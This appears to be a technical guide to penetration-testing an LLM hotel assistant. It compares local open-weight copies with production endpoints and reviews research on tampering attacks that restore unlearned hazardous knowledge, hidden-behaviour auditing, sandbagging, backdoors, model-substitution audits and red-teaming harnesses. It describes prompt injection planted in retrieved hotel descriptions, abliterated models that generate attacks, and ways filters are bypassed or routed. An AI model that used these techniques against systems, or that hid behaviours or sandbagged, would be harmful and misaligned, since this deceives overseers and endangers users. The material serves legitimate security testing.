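Suppose the local copy gives a prohibited answer to 30 of 100 test inputs. At the endpoint, the content filter might block all 30, or the system prompt might lead the model to decline most of them. Reporting all 30 as product faults would then be a false alarm. They would still be worth recording, because the filter may be the only protection against those answers, and the company could later switch it off.

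Vulnerabilities that a local test misses are more serious than its false alarms. The system prompt may contain a confidential discount rule, which the local copy can't reveal because it never received it. Hotels write the descriptions that the assistant retrieves, so a dishonest hotel could plant instructions in one, but a test of the bare model would never retrieve it. If the local copy produces a call to the cancellation tool, nothing happens, so the tester can't see whether the application would have asked the guest to confirm.

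Authorisation happens entirely outside the weights. When a guest asks for booking 4182, the application has to check that the booking belongs to the guest's account. A local copy of the model has no accounts, so a tester can't test that check on it. An application can also leak data between users even when the model works correctly, for example by storing an answer for reuse and sending it to the wrong person, or by attaching one guest's conversation history to another's session. Finding such a fault requires at least two accounts on a running system.

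A tester can narrow the gap by giving the local copy the real system prompt, sample documents and mock tools, but has to check separately how closely this replica matches the product.

A downloaded copy stays the same, while the client and its suppliers keep changing the product behind the endpoint. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make an audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and recommend stating the conditions under which a finding holds. For an endpoint test, these include the date, the model version if known, and the filter settings.

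### How large the measured differences are

Che and colleagues ran one of the more careful comparisons on a fixed set of models. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024, and applied eight unlearning methods meant to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. This gave them 65 test models, counting different stages of training and one model released by another group. They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

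They then tried to restore the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the input and six *tampering attacks*, which changed the weights or activations. The fine-tuning attacks were limited to 16 training steps and 128 examples. The next table gives accuracy for the original model and four of the eight unlearning methods.

| Model | Before attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
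|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU (random misdirection) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The best input attack recovered almost none of the accuracy the model lost through representation rerouting, but fine-tuning restored nearly all of it. Only the models trained for tamper resistance withstood fine-tuning, and they often had trouble writing fluently, so their robustness is of little practical use. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack.

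The input attacks in this experiment were stronger than those available to an endpoint tester. Two of the five needed gradients and a third used token probabilities, so only the other two, an automated rewriting method and a human-written prompt, could have worked through text alone. The table reports the best result from all five, so a tester limited to those two could at most have matched its figures. The experiment therefore compares changing the input with changing the model, not black-box with white-box access.

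The restored knowledge matters to someone deciding whether to publish weights. The travel company needs to know whether fine-tuning results predict what an attacker could do with text. Che and colleagues present fine-tuning as a test with a safety margin, harsher than the text attacks a model will face. To check this, they used attacks from UK AISI that the researchers working on the defences had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or exceeded those attacks on 60 of the 65 models. Adding tampering results to a statistical prediction of the worst input attack modestly raised its correlation with the outcome, from 0.77 to 0.83. In another experiment, on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, they found no clear evidence of a reliable correlation, which they attribute to the small sample.

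All of these models derive from one 8-billion-parameter model, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems. More recent tools make such experiments easier to repeat. *TamperBench* (2026), for example, combines fine-tuning and other tampering attacks in one framework and measures how harmful and how capable a model is afterwards.

A comparison with a newer, larger model suggested almost the opposite. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model, writing 25,000 tokens before it submitted ten guesses about the behaviour. A run counted as successful if another model judged any of the ten correct. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each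 combination of model and tool.

With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best white-box tools beat ordinary chat on some models but never matched the best black-box tools overall. The top result, 58.0%, came from having a second model write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Two related methods came close: having the target model write the user's next message reached 53.2%, and having it continue an answer that someone else had begun reached 51.6%. Without the second model's help, the agent did no better with these methods than with ordinary chat.

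White-box tools, which read or alter activations, helped most on the easier models, which had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confession. Average success on these models rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools did worse than ordinary chat by an average of three to four percentage points. Altering activations to make a model more "honest" cut success to 22.3% across all models, apparently because the models admitted to faults they did not have and the agent pursued those faults.

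One example of how the tools could help involves models that were sceptical of AI regulation when asked about particular laws. In one set of runs, the agent identified this scepticism once in 16 tries with chat, 8 times with a tool that breaks activations into recognisable features, and 14 times with one that describes activations in words. It succeeded 15 times with each of two black-box methods. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the agent often received useful evidence but ignored or misread it. An experienced person might do better with the same tools.

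The hotel tester may still need the weights, because the black-box methods that did best require control over the prompt's format. The tester must be able to remove the chat formatting, start the model's answer for it, or make it write as the user. A local copy allows all of these, while a product endpoint usually allows none. Even the agent's ordinary chat access gave it more control than a typical product endpoint would, because it could write the system prompt. The result suggests that much of a local copy's practical value may come from control over the prompt's format, which takes far less expertise to use than gradients or activations.

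Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify *sandbagging* models, which deliberately perform below their ability. Neither Che's group nor Sheshadri's compared a tester limited to a finished product's endpoint with one who also had the weights. A client deciding what to pay for would need that comparison, but can only roughly guess its outcome from these experiments.

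### Access levels and the value of documents

Charnock and colleagues treat access as a combination of what evaluators can do to the model, what the developer tells them, and how long they have. They propose three levels of access for outside evaluations of the most advanced models, and relate them to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
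| Model | Queries, the model's written reasoning, a version without training to refuse, safety classifiers on or off | Token probabilities, sampling controls, fine-tuning, classifier responses | Activations, gradients, full access to the classifiers |
| Information | System prompt, tools and permissions, safeguards and their measured performance | Tool and data configuration, sampling settings, internal test methods | Agent design, filter thresholds, full internal test reports |
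| Time | At least 20 business days | No change | More than 20 business days |

The hotel tester has a URL, two accounts and 12 hours, which is much less access than AL1 gives. Charnock and colleagues label AL1 black-box, but it lets an evaluator switch off the safety classifiers and read the system prompt. Charnock and colleagues based their levels on published practice, earlier research and discussions with experts. No experiment has shown how many more faults evaluators find at each level. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels are a separate scale that describes how much confidence an audit can support.

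Still, the "Information" row is a useful list of what to request for a penetration test. The travel company may have no weights to give, but it can quickly share the system prompt. If the assistant won't discuss refunds, the prompt may show that the company told it not to. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that when a model doesn't answer a dangerous question, the system prompt can help an evaluator tell whether it lacks the ability or is following a safety rule.

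A list of the assistant's tools can save requests. Suppose 60 of the 600 test inputs try to trigger refunds, and the list shows that the assistant has no refund tool. With five attempts per input, dropping them frees 300 requests, which the tester could use on the booking lookup. The list might also show that the model itself supplies the guest's account number to that lookup. This detail, which the weights would not have revealed, would suggest a serious authorisation fault before the tester had sent anything.

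Configuration can help a tester as much as the weights, or more, with questions about the application, but it can't replace the weights for questions about the model. Charnock and colleagues say that different kinds of access do not appear to be substitutes for one another, and give the example of a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Backdoors remain very hard to find through queries, even for an evaluator with the full training data and the developer's specification.

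Some clients withhold documents because they want to know what an uninformed attacker could do. They can test both with and without the documents by withholding them on the first night and releasing them before the second. The testers should then state in the report which findings depended on the documents, since an attacker without them might need longer to reach the same point, although an attacker also has more than two nights.

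### Matching access to the client's question

The table below lists questions the travel company might ask and the least access that could produce a useful answer to each. Where it lists a local copy, de facto white-box access would also be enough. Any attack found on a local copy needs to be confirmed at the endpoint before it is reported as a fault in the product.

| Client's question | Least access needed | What the answer leaves open |
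|---|---|---|
| Can one guest see another's booking? | Endpoint and two test accounts | Faults that appear only with other account types |
| How often does the assistant misstate cancellation terms? | Endpoint and a representative set of questions | Rare or deliberately provoked errors |
| Can text in a hotel description trigger a cancellation? | Endpoint, a test description and a dummy reservation system with logs | Whether the real reservation system would accept the request |
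| Did the filter or the model stop an attack? | Endpoint and the filter's logs | How the model would behave without the filter |
| Would the model be safe if the filter failed? | A test endpoint with the filter off, or a local copy with the real system prompt | Inputs that nobody tried |
| How likely is one specific, rare output? | Token probabilities for the deployed prompt | Other outputs that do the same harm |
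| Do strange-looking strings defeat the model's refusals? | Local copy with gradients | Whether such strings get past the deployed filter |
| Has training removed dangerous knowledge or only suppressed it? | Permission to fine-tune | Whether an attacker could recover it with text alone |
| Does the model contain a backdoor? | Local copy, preferably with training records | Backdoors that current methods cannot detect |

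## Checking whether a local copy can stand in for the endpoint

A tester who has downloaded the open-weight model behind the hotel assistant can first try thousands of inputs on the local copy, which takes only computing time, and then use the 7,200 endpoint requests on the ones that worked best. An attacker who learned the model's name could do the same.

Testing inputs on a local copy first saves requests only if the copy and the endpoint behave alike. If the copy is easier to attack, the tester wastes requests on inputs that had little chance of working on the endpoint. The error is harder to notice when the copy is harder to attack, because a tester who drops every input that failed locally never learns which ones would have worked on the endpoint.

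### Why the same model can behave differently

A model's name identifies at best a set of weights. The provider and the client decide how to run them, and many of their decisions change the output.

| What can differ | Effect on the output | Where the tester can look |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The name may now point to newer weights, or the client may have fine-tuned them | Client's configuration, provider's response |
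| Numerical precision | Providers often store weights in fewer bits (*quantization*) to save memory, which shifts token probabilities | Provider's model listing |
| Inference engine | The programs that run the weights differ in rounding, caching and default settings | Provider, if it discloses this |
| Chat template | Different markers may separate system, user and model text | Files published with the weights |
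| Sampling settings | *Temperature* makes unlikely tokens more or less likely, and cut-offs remove some of them altogether | Application code, provider's defaults |
| Penalties | Tokens that have already appeared become less likely | Application code, provider's defaults |
| Hidden system prompt | The model follows instructions that the tester cannot see | Client, provider's documentation |
| Routing | Another model answers some of the requests | Provider's response, client's logs |

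Testers can easily overlook the inference engine, but the same model can score differently on different engines. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models on five engines and a reference implementation, keeping the weights, prompts, precision and hardware the same and always taking the most probable token. One small reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, solved 78.5% of a set of school maths problems on the reference implementation but 61.9% on Ollama, a popular engine for running models locally. This gap was unusually large. On the same problems, the larger Qwen3 30B scored within a tenth of a point on every engine. Pape and colleagues attribute the differences partly to numerical drift and partly to default settings that a user can correct, so a tester should find out which engine the provider runs and copy its settings.

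Evidence is mixed on whether a model's text reveals its precision. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared pairs of endpoints that offered the same model at different declared precision. Using only the text, its method separated the two Qwen3-235B endpoints perfectly, but it scored 0.67 for DeepSeek V3.2, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The endpoints in each pair came from different providers, so something other than precision may explain the difference. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish each of four models from its 8-bit version, and accuracy stayed near 50%, about what guessing would achieve. Quantization alone may make little detectable difference to ordinary answers, but it could still affect a borderline refusal.

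A provider may update the weights behind a model name without any action by the client, and the same name may refer to different models for different customers. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the model behind an alias for its cyber models can change and depends on the access OpenAI has approved. Two testing firms could therefore send identical requests under one model name and reach different models.

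### What happens to a request that a safety classifier flags

Routing deserves separate attention in a penetration test because safety systems route requests by content. An ordinary question reaches the model the client pays for, but an attack may trigger a filter or an error message, or go to an older model. The local copy has none of these.

Developers can set Anthropic's API to pass flagged requests to another model. They can name up to three substitutes or let Anthropic choose one based on the category of suspected harm. If the substitute is overloaded, the user gets a refusal, so whether the same input is answered can depend on how busy the substitute is. When the classifier stops a streamed answer partway through, the substitute continues from the text already written, so a tester may receive a single answer written by two models.

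Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically unless the user turns this off. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists penetration testing among the requests that may move a conversation from Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 to the less capable Opus 4.8. The classifiers that trigger the switch also check files, search results and other material the model reads. If an assistant used one of these models with a substitute configured, a sentence planted in a hotel description might change which model answered a guest's harmless question.

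When a customer with zero data retention sends a suspicious cyber request, OpenAI's API may return the error code "cyber_policy" for that request, sometimes in the middle of a stream. For other customers, OpenAI checks whether suspicious traffic passes a threshold and may then temporarily withdraw access, after which requests return the same code. The result of a test input then depends on what the tester sent earlier. OpenAI may have cut off the account after the first few attacks, so a run of 50 such errors doesn't show how the model would have answered the rest.

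According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, an extra safety check can delay an answer before releasing or withholding it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes an earlier arrangement in which the company sent high-risk traffic meant for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. The request logs recorded which model had answered.

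When a filter in Google's Gemini API blocks the input or the response, the request fails with a 400 error and a reason such as "safety" or "jailbreak". Google's *Safety settings* also explains that the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, while some built-in protections are always on. Two applications on the same Gemini model can therefore have different filters. The hosting platform can also add a filter. Google runs its own classifier on images sent to Claude models on its enterprise platform, looking for suspected child sexual abuse material. Google's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that this classifier is separate from Anthropic's filters and that a block by it returns status 200.

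A tester should ask the client to pass through or log the name of the model that answered each request, the stop reason and any error code. Answers from a substitute model should go in a separate column of the results, because comparing them with the local copy's answers doesn't show whether the copy matches the model the endpoint normally uses.

### Why asking the model its name proves little

The simplest way to identify a model is to ask it. Cai and colleagues asked several open-weight models and their 8-bit versions to identify themselves, 500 times each. The answers gave at most the model family and its developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. Fewer than 5% of the answers about size or precision were correct, and many of the rest were refusals or made-up figures.

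A system prompt can also change how a model identifies itself. Cai and colleagues used one to tell Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, and the share of correct answers fell sharply for all three. Some models occasionally contradicted the instruction. Application developers have an innocent reason to assign a different identity, since a hotel assistant, for example, usually has its own name and personality.

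Matching answers word for word is too strict a test. Cai's group sent 100 questions to several providers of two open-weight models, always asking for the most probable token, and ran the same questions locally. The outputs never matched exactly. One different token early in an answer changes everything that follows, so a mismatch is normal even when the weights are the same.

The client's configuration and the model name in the provider's response are better evidence, but both depend on the provider being truthful. The provider's word is usually enough if a large cloud company serves the model under contract. It may not be if the client buys access through a reseller, who can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. Researchers have developed statistical tests for detecting this kind of substitution, which a tester can use.

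### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two piles of answers to the same prompts, one from reference weights and one from the endpoint. They count two answers as similar to the extent that they have the same token in the same position. Write k for this similarity, y and y′ for two reference answers, and w and w′ for two endpoint answers. The distance between the piles is

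MMD = average k(y, y′) + average k(w, w′) − 2 × average k(y, w).

MMD stands for *maximum mean discrepancy*. If answers share 14 positions on average within each pile but only 11 across the piles, the distance is 14 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 6. If both piles come from the same distribution, the expected distance is zero. To find out how large the distance can get by chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the piles many times and recalculates it each time.

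With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median *power* of 77.4%, meaning it detected a real change about three times out of four. The changes included quantization, fine-tuning and watermarking (hidden patterns that mark text as machine-made). In the summer of 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models. Some of these were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been. For the hotel tester, the 250 requests would take 25 minutes and cost $3.50.

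The method is currently unreliable when a provider replaces only some of the answers. In an experiment by Cai's group on large Llama models, it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from an 8-bit version. Because the method tests whether two distributions are equal, an honest provider that uses its own temperature or penalties will also fail. The 11 flagged endpoints differed from the reference, but this doesn't show that any provider cheated.

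The same test can help detect silent updates by comparing an endpoint's responses with its earlier ones. The hotel tester has 200 control inputs, exactly enough to send the same ten questions ten times each on both nights and compare the two sets of responses. The test would have less power than with 25 questions. Questions about prices and availability would be unsuitable because those change overnight even if the model doesn't.

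### API-TAIL, step by step

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that tolerates legitimate differences in settings. The method is based on the idea that a different temperature or penalty shifts all the answers a little, whereas a substitute model produces a few answers that look strange at any temperature. The auditor sends, for example, 200 prompts, collects one answer to each, and then analyzes the answers using a local copy of the model that the provider claims to serve.

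The first step scores how surprising each answer is. The auditor feeds the prompt and the returned answer through the local copy, which gives a probability for every possible token at each position i. The *surprisal* sᵢ is minus the logarithm of the probability of the token that actually appeared, so an unlikely token has high surprisal. The same probabilities determine the average surprisal to expect at that position, Hᵢ, and its variance, σᵢ². For an answer scored at temperature T,

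z(T) = Σᵢ (sᵢ − Hᵢ) / √(Σᵢ σᵢ²).

The numerator is the total excess surprisal, and the denominator is the variation that the claimed model would normally show. For an answer of 30 tokens with an expected surprisal of 1.0 and a variance of 1.2 at each position, the denominator is √(30 × 1.2) = 6. If the actual surprisal averages 1.2, then z = 6/6 = 1, which is unremarkable. If it averages 1.7, then z = 21/6 = 3.5, and the claimed model would rarely write such an answer.

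Next, the auditor fits one temperature to the whole batch. The auditor may not know which temperature the provider used, and scoring at the wrong one would make every answer look too surprising or too predictable. The auditor tries each value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the z scores closest to zero. The fitted temperature accounts for the shift that all the answers share.

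The auditor then counts the answers with z above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, 200 answers from an honest provider would include about 0.27 of these on average. In practice, penalties or a default system prompt raise the count.

The last step therefore sets the threshold by experiment. The auditor generates answers on the local copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, which vary in temperature, cut-offs, penalties, precision and system prompt. For each configuration, the auditor simulates many honest audits and finds the count that 95% of them do not exceed. The highest of these counts becomes the threshold, and the auditor flags any endpoint that exceeds it. In the main experiments, the threshold was 5 to 8 answers out of 200.

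Mei and colleagues tested the audit on two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. One type of request used fixed settings and allowed at most 30 tokens, and the other used the provider's default settings and allowed up to 400. On 26 endpoints that they classed as honest and ordinary, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. They then simulated dishonest endpoints by replacing some of the claimed model's answers with answers from cheaper models. With 10% of the answers replaced and 200 requests, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request type.

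All three weaker results involved Qwen3.6-27B, the release before the one the provider claimed to serve. The audit failed almost completely when the answers were long and came from the developer's own platform, with a power of at most 0.07 even when a quarter of the answers were replaced and 400 requests were used. On the same long requests, it was much better at catching answers from another company's copy of Qwen3.6-27B, with a power of 0.69 when 10% of the answers were replaced and 200 requests were used. So the result can depend on who hosts the substitute as well as on which model it is. The failure matters to a security tester because an older release may lack the newer one's safety training.

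The new audit did far better than Model Equality Testing in these experiments. When Mei and colleagues set the older test's threshold to tolerate the same honest configurations, it caught none of the simulated substitutions at the main setting. They ran their own adaptation of the older test, but a second check with settings closer to the original design also gave a power of zero.

### What a pass leaves open

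The audit requires the claimed model's weights, so nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can use it on their closed models. *KBF* (2026) offers an alternative for clients who buy such models through a reseller, which is to compare the reseller's endpoint with the developer's official one. It sends both endpoints harmless factual questions near the limit of the model's knowledge, where models differ in what they get right and in the mistakes they repeat. The method detected all 155 money-saving substitutions tested across 16 endpoints and rejected none of the 16 controls without a substitution. A client can use it to check a reseller, but it doesn't give the tester a local copy to practise on.

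Even when the tester has the weights, the method is hard to apply to a finished product. One endpoint in the API-TAIL study openly added its own system prompt, and the audit flagged it in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with long ones. The hotel assistant has a long system prompt and retrieved documents, so the audit would probably flag it even if the weights matched exactly. The tester could instead audit the served model through the travel company's account with its provider, if the rules of engagement allow this. The tester could also give the local copy the real system prompt and documents before scoring, but this approach would need testing first.

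Passing the audit would not show that the copy and the endpoint respond alike to attacks. Mei and colleagues used everyday conversations, code and maths, and in their simulations every request had the same chance of reaching the substitute. Safety routing diverts suspicious requests but leaves everyday ones alone, so an endpoint could pass the audit and still send most attacks to another model. Endpoints with weights quantized to 4 bits also passed on short answers, although such heavy rounding might affect how a model handles a carefully built attack.

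*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, came closer to a security test by running Model Equality Testing on two collections of harmful requests as well as on science and maths questions. It warns that a pass does not certify that a model is served faithfully, because the test covers only the samples evaluated. Equal wording is also stricter than a penetration tester needs, because two systems can refuse in different words and be equally safe.

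### Whether findings on one model carry over to another

The tester's local model is often an earlier release of the deployed model, the public version of a model the client has fine-tuned, or an unrelated model that the tester hopes is similar.

Some findings from a local model will probably carry over to the endpoint. The attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 that Casper and colleagues cite began with searches on open models, so at least some attacks transfer between different developers' models. Related models also write alike. Gao and colleagues measured the distances between 13 models and found that those in the same family tended to be closer together than those of similar size. They suggest that training data matters more than scale. On this evidence, a smaller model from the same family as the endpoint would be a better stand-in than an unrelated model with the same number of parameters.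 The difficulty of detecting Qwen3.6 answers among those from Qwen3.8 also supports this. However, these comparisons concern ordinary text, and developers often change a model's refusals more than its prose.

The evidence against using a local copy as a stand-in is more direct, and some of it comes from models with identical weights. On JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing whether a model will comply, the vulnerability of DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B to attacks varied by 8.9 percentage points when only the inference engine changed. A difference in overall rates can also hide a larger difference on individual inputs. On the maths problems, this model's scores on Ollama and the reference implementation were 16.6 points apart, but its answers differed on 27% of the questions. If attacks behave similarly, two systems could have the same attack success rate while being vulnerable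 to different inputs.

Fine-tuning widens the gap between the local copy and the endpoint. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on computer code for 42 steps and could detect the change in how it continued Wikipedia articles. A client who has trained a model only on hotel conversations may therefore have changed its behaviour on other topics too. In Che's experiments, eight ways of removing knowledge from one Llama model left it vulnerable to attack to different degrees, which shows how much that vulnerability depends on the last stages of training.

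Providers also change the defences around the weights. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026. It relies on refusals trained into the model, classifiers outside it, and later detection of misuse. An attack that gets past the refusals on a local copy has not been tested against the classifiers or the misuse detection.

A local success is a good reason to try an input on the endpoint, but weak grounds for reporting a fault. A general weakness, such as obeying instructions found in retrieved text, seems more likely to carry over than a string that a search has fitted to one model's exact probabilities. Local results also overstate how well these fitted strings work, because the tester keeps only the best ones. If the tester tries 10,000 strings and keeps the best 50, some of those 50 were lucky and would do worse even in a second local run.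 Rerunning the 50 locally takes little time and should come before any request to the endpoint.

### A shared set of inputs

The most useful comparison for the hotel test is to run the first night's 600 test inputs on the local copy, five times each as on the endpoint. This takes about 25 minutes and needs no extra endpoint requests. The tester chose these inputs before any rehearsal, so they aren't biased towards the copy.

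The copy should match the deployed system as closely as the client's information allows, with the same model version, precision, chat template and sampling settings, the real system prompt, sample hotel descriptions and mock tools. The same judge has to mark both sets of answers. An input counts as successful if at least one of its five attempts succeeded. Five attempts give only a rough picture, since random variation between repeats will cause some disagreement between the copy and the endpoint. Running the set twice on the local copy shows how much disagreement to expect from random variation alone.

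Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Succeeded at the endpoint | Failed at the endpoint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded on the local copy | 36 | 54 | 90 |
| Failed on the local copy | 12 | 498 | 510 |
| Total | 48 | 552 | 600 |

The local copy and the endpoint agree on 534 of the 600 inputs (89%), but this overstates how well the copy predicts the endpoint, because most inputs failed on both. A copy that refused every input would agree with the endpoint on 92%. Endpoint success rates grouped by local result are more informative. Of the 90 inputs that succeeded locally, 36 (40%) also succeeded at the endpoint. Of the 510 that failed locally, 12 (just over 2%) succeeded at the endpoint.

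Rehearsal is worthwhile in this example. The second night has 2,000 requests for adaptive tests, enough for 400 inputs with five attempts each. If the tester sent 400 new, similar inputs without rehearsing them, about 32 (8%) would succeed. If the tester instead sent 400 inputs that had worked on the copy, and the 40% rate held, about 160 would succeed. The real number would probably be lower, because heavily optimised attacks tend to fit the copy too closely. If the first row had shown 7 successes out of 90, the copy would have been no better than chance at choosing inputs, and the tester should have set it aside.

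The tester should find out why the 54 prompts that worked on the local copy failed at the endpoint. Error codes, stop reasons and the client's filter logs can show which ones a guardrail blocked. If it blocked nearly all of them, the copy may still represent the target model well. If the deployed model itself refused most of them, the tester should recheck the copy's version, system prompt and settings.

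A tester who tried inputs on the local copy first would have discarded the 12 that worked only at the endpoint. These may exploit a tool, a retrieved document or a line in the system prompt that the copy lacks. The tester should reserve perhaps 400 of the second night's requests for sending variations of them straight to the assistant.

Before a local finding can be reported as a fault in the product, it has to succeed at the endpoint, in the form a guest could send and with the guardrails on. The 1,000 confirmation requests allow 20 attempts at each of 50 findings. If there are more than 50, the tester can group those that seem to have the same cause and confirm a few from each group. For each confirmed finding, the tester records the date and the name of the model that answered. A finding that works only on the local copy can still be reported under a separate heading, as a weakness in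 the model that did not succeed against the deployed system on the nights of the test.

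## Connecting the tool and proving that it tests the right thing

Every result in the hotel test depends on a *harness*, the code that turns a test input into a request and turns the response into text for the judge. A faulty harness often keeps running, and it can fill the log with harmless answers, so that the log looks like one from a secure product.

### Building the request

The tester starts by using the assistant as a guest would, logging in with a test account and asking a question. The tester then copies the request that the browser sent, using either the browser's developer tools or an *intercepting proxy*, a program such as Burp Suite that records the traffic between two machines.

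garak is a free scanner that sends prepared attack prompts to a model and checks the answers for signs of failure. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, its REST connector works with any REST endpoint (an ordinary web interface for programs) that returns plain text or JSON, a common format for labelled data. The tester copies the address and headers from the captured request into a short configuration file and writes `$INPUT` where the guest's question was. garak replaces this marker with each test input in turn. It replaces a second marker, `$KEY`, with the credential, which it reads from outside the file. The tester can then store the file with the evidence without exposing the login.

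The tester also has to specify which part of the response contains the reply. The hotel assistant might return a conversation number, a list of sources and the reply, but only the reply should go to the judge. The next table compares the documented defaults for garak's connector with invented settings for the hotel test.

| Setting | Default | Hotel test |
|---|---|---|
| Request body | The test input alone | JSON with `$INPUT` in the message field |
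| Response | Plain text | JSON, reply field only |
| Time-out | 20 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Maximum output | 150 tokens | The assistant's own limit |
| Status codes to retry | 429 | 429 |
| Status codes to skip | None | None |

The 20-second time-out may be too short for this assistant. Answers tend to be slowest when the model uses its tools, for example to search for rooms, so a short time-out would exclude the most important cases. The application may also continue processing a request after the testing tool has timed out. A booking cancellation could then reach the dummy reservation system with no response in the test log.

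The hotel assistant's answers average 400 tokens, above garak's default limit of 150. However, garak's request template has placeholders only for the input and the key, so the limit may never reach a custom endpoint. The tester should check the length of real answers to see whether the limit applies.

Retrying after a 429 helps only if the cause is a temporary rate limit, and each retry uses a request. Promptfoo, another open-source testing tool, retries rate limits, server errors and network failures up to four times by default, according to its *HTTP/HTTPS API*. One test input could therefore use five requests, and in the worst case the broad pass would grow from 3,000 requests to 15,000, twice the total budget for both nights.

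Skipping a status code is riskier than retrying it. If the hotel application passed on the 400 code that Azure OpenAI uses for blocked prompts, and the tester had set garak to skip that code, every block by the filter would be missing from the results.

PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source framework for red teaming, can accept the whole captured request, with `{PROMPT}` in place of the guest's question. Microsoft's *HTTP Target* demonstrates this on Bing Image Creator, which has no programming interface, using a request copied from a browser. The copied request includes the login, which is in the cookies.

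A pasted request can fail without the tester noticing. Test inputs often contain quotation marks, and in JSON an unescaped quotation mark ends the string early. Microsoft's example avoids this with a converter that escapes special characters. Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.prompt_target.http_target.http_target* shows that without the converter, PyRIT sends the broken request anyway. The code also doesn't check the response status, so the server's error message goes to the judge as the assistant's reply unless the tester's own parsing function catches it.

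If the tester forgets the `{PROMPT}` marker, PyRIT sends the captured request unchanged. All 600 requests would then contain the same question about breakfast, and all 600 tests would pass. PyRIT also converts the URL path to lower case, which would corrupt a conversation ID containing capitals. The tester can catch both faults quickly by sending one test input through the intercepting proxy and comparing the resulting request, character by character, with the guest's original.

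### Sessions and streaming

The hotel assistant stores each conversation on its server under an ID. If the ID from the captured request stays in the template, every test input joins the same conversation, and the assistant answers the four-hundredth input with the earlier attacks still in its context. Promptfoo can create a new ID for each test case. It can also read the ID that the server assigns and send it with later messages. Scripted conversations require this.

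The opposite fault appears in Microsoft's PyRIT example, from a run in February 2026. A generator model attacked an Azure-hosted model over two turns, and the printed result shows them as one conversation. But the request template could hold only one message, and the service it called does not store earlier turns. The target model therefore received the second message without the first, so a tester would be wrong to report this as a two-turn success.

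*Augustus* (2026), the documentation for a scanner from the security firm Praetorian, describes a method that removes a refused turn from the conversation and continues from an earlier point. This assumes that the tool sends the history with each request. When the server keeps the history, as the hotel's does, the refused turn stays in it, and the tool's record no longer matches what the model received. Augustus has a setting that turns off the removal for such targets.

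Many assistants stream an answer in fragments, which the harness has to join. Augustus does this automatically for server-sent events, a common streaming format. With Promptfoo, the tester has to write a few lines of code. Promptfoo usually recommends against streaming because it waits for the full answer before scoring. A security test should still use streaming if guests receive streamed answers, because an output guardrail that cuts off a streamed answer partway might withhold all of it if the application sent it in one piece.

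Walton reports that chat features increasingly stream over WebSockets, which stay open so that both sides can send messages at any time. His tool, LLMHaxor, sends its requests through Burp's Intruder, which works with ordinary web requests. He therefore added a proxy that collects the WebSocket messages and presents them to Intruder as a normal response.

### AblitaFuzzer and its claim about other tools

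AblitaFuzzer shows the whole process on a small scale. Ready Tensor's *AblitaFuzzer* describes the tool as a proof of concept, still in alpha and not intended for production systems. The sample output is dated July 2024.

An *abliterated model* is an open-weight model that someone has edited so that it no longer refuses requests. AblitaFuzzer runs one on the tester's machine, usually through Ollama, as its generator model. This model generates a batch of new attack prompts, 20 by default, using several known ones as seeds. The tool then sends the batch to the target's URL, stores the responses as JSON and stops. It has a few simple functions for analyzing the responses, but a person has to decide, by hand or with a larger tool, which attacks worked and what to try next.

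The generator model writes all 20 prompts before the first response arrives, so the method does not adapt within a run, although its developer calls it "self-adaptive". Any adaptation comes from the tester, who can choose different seeds for the next batch. A batch takes two minutes to send at the hotel's permitted rate, which makes it a quick first check, but 20 inputs can cover only a few kinds of attack.

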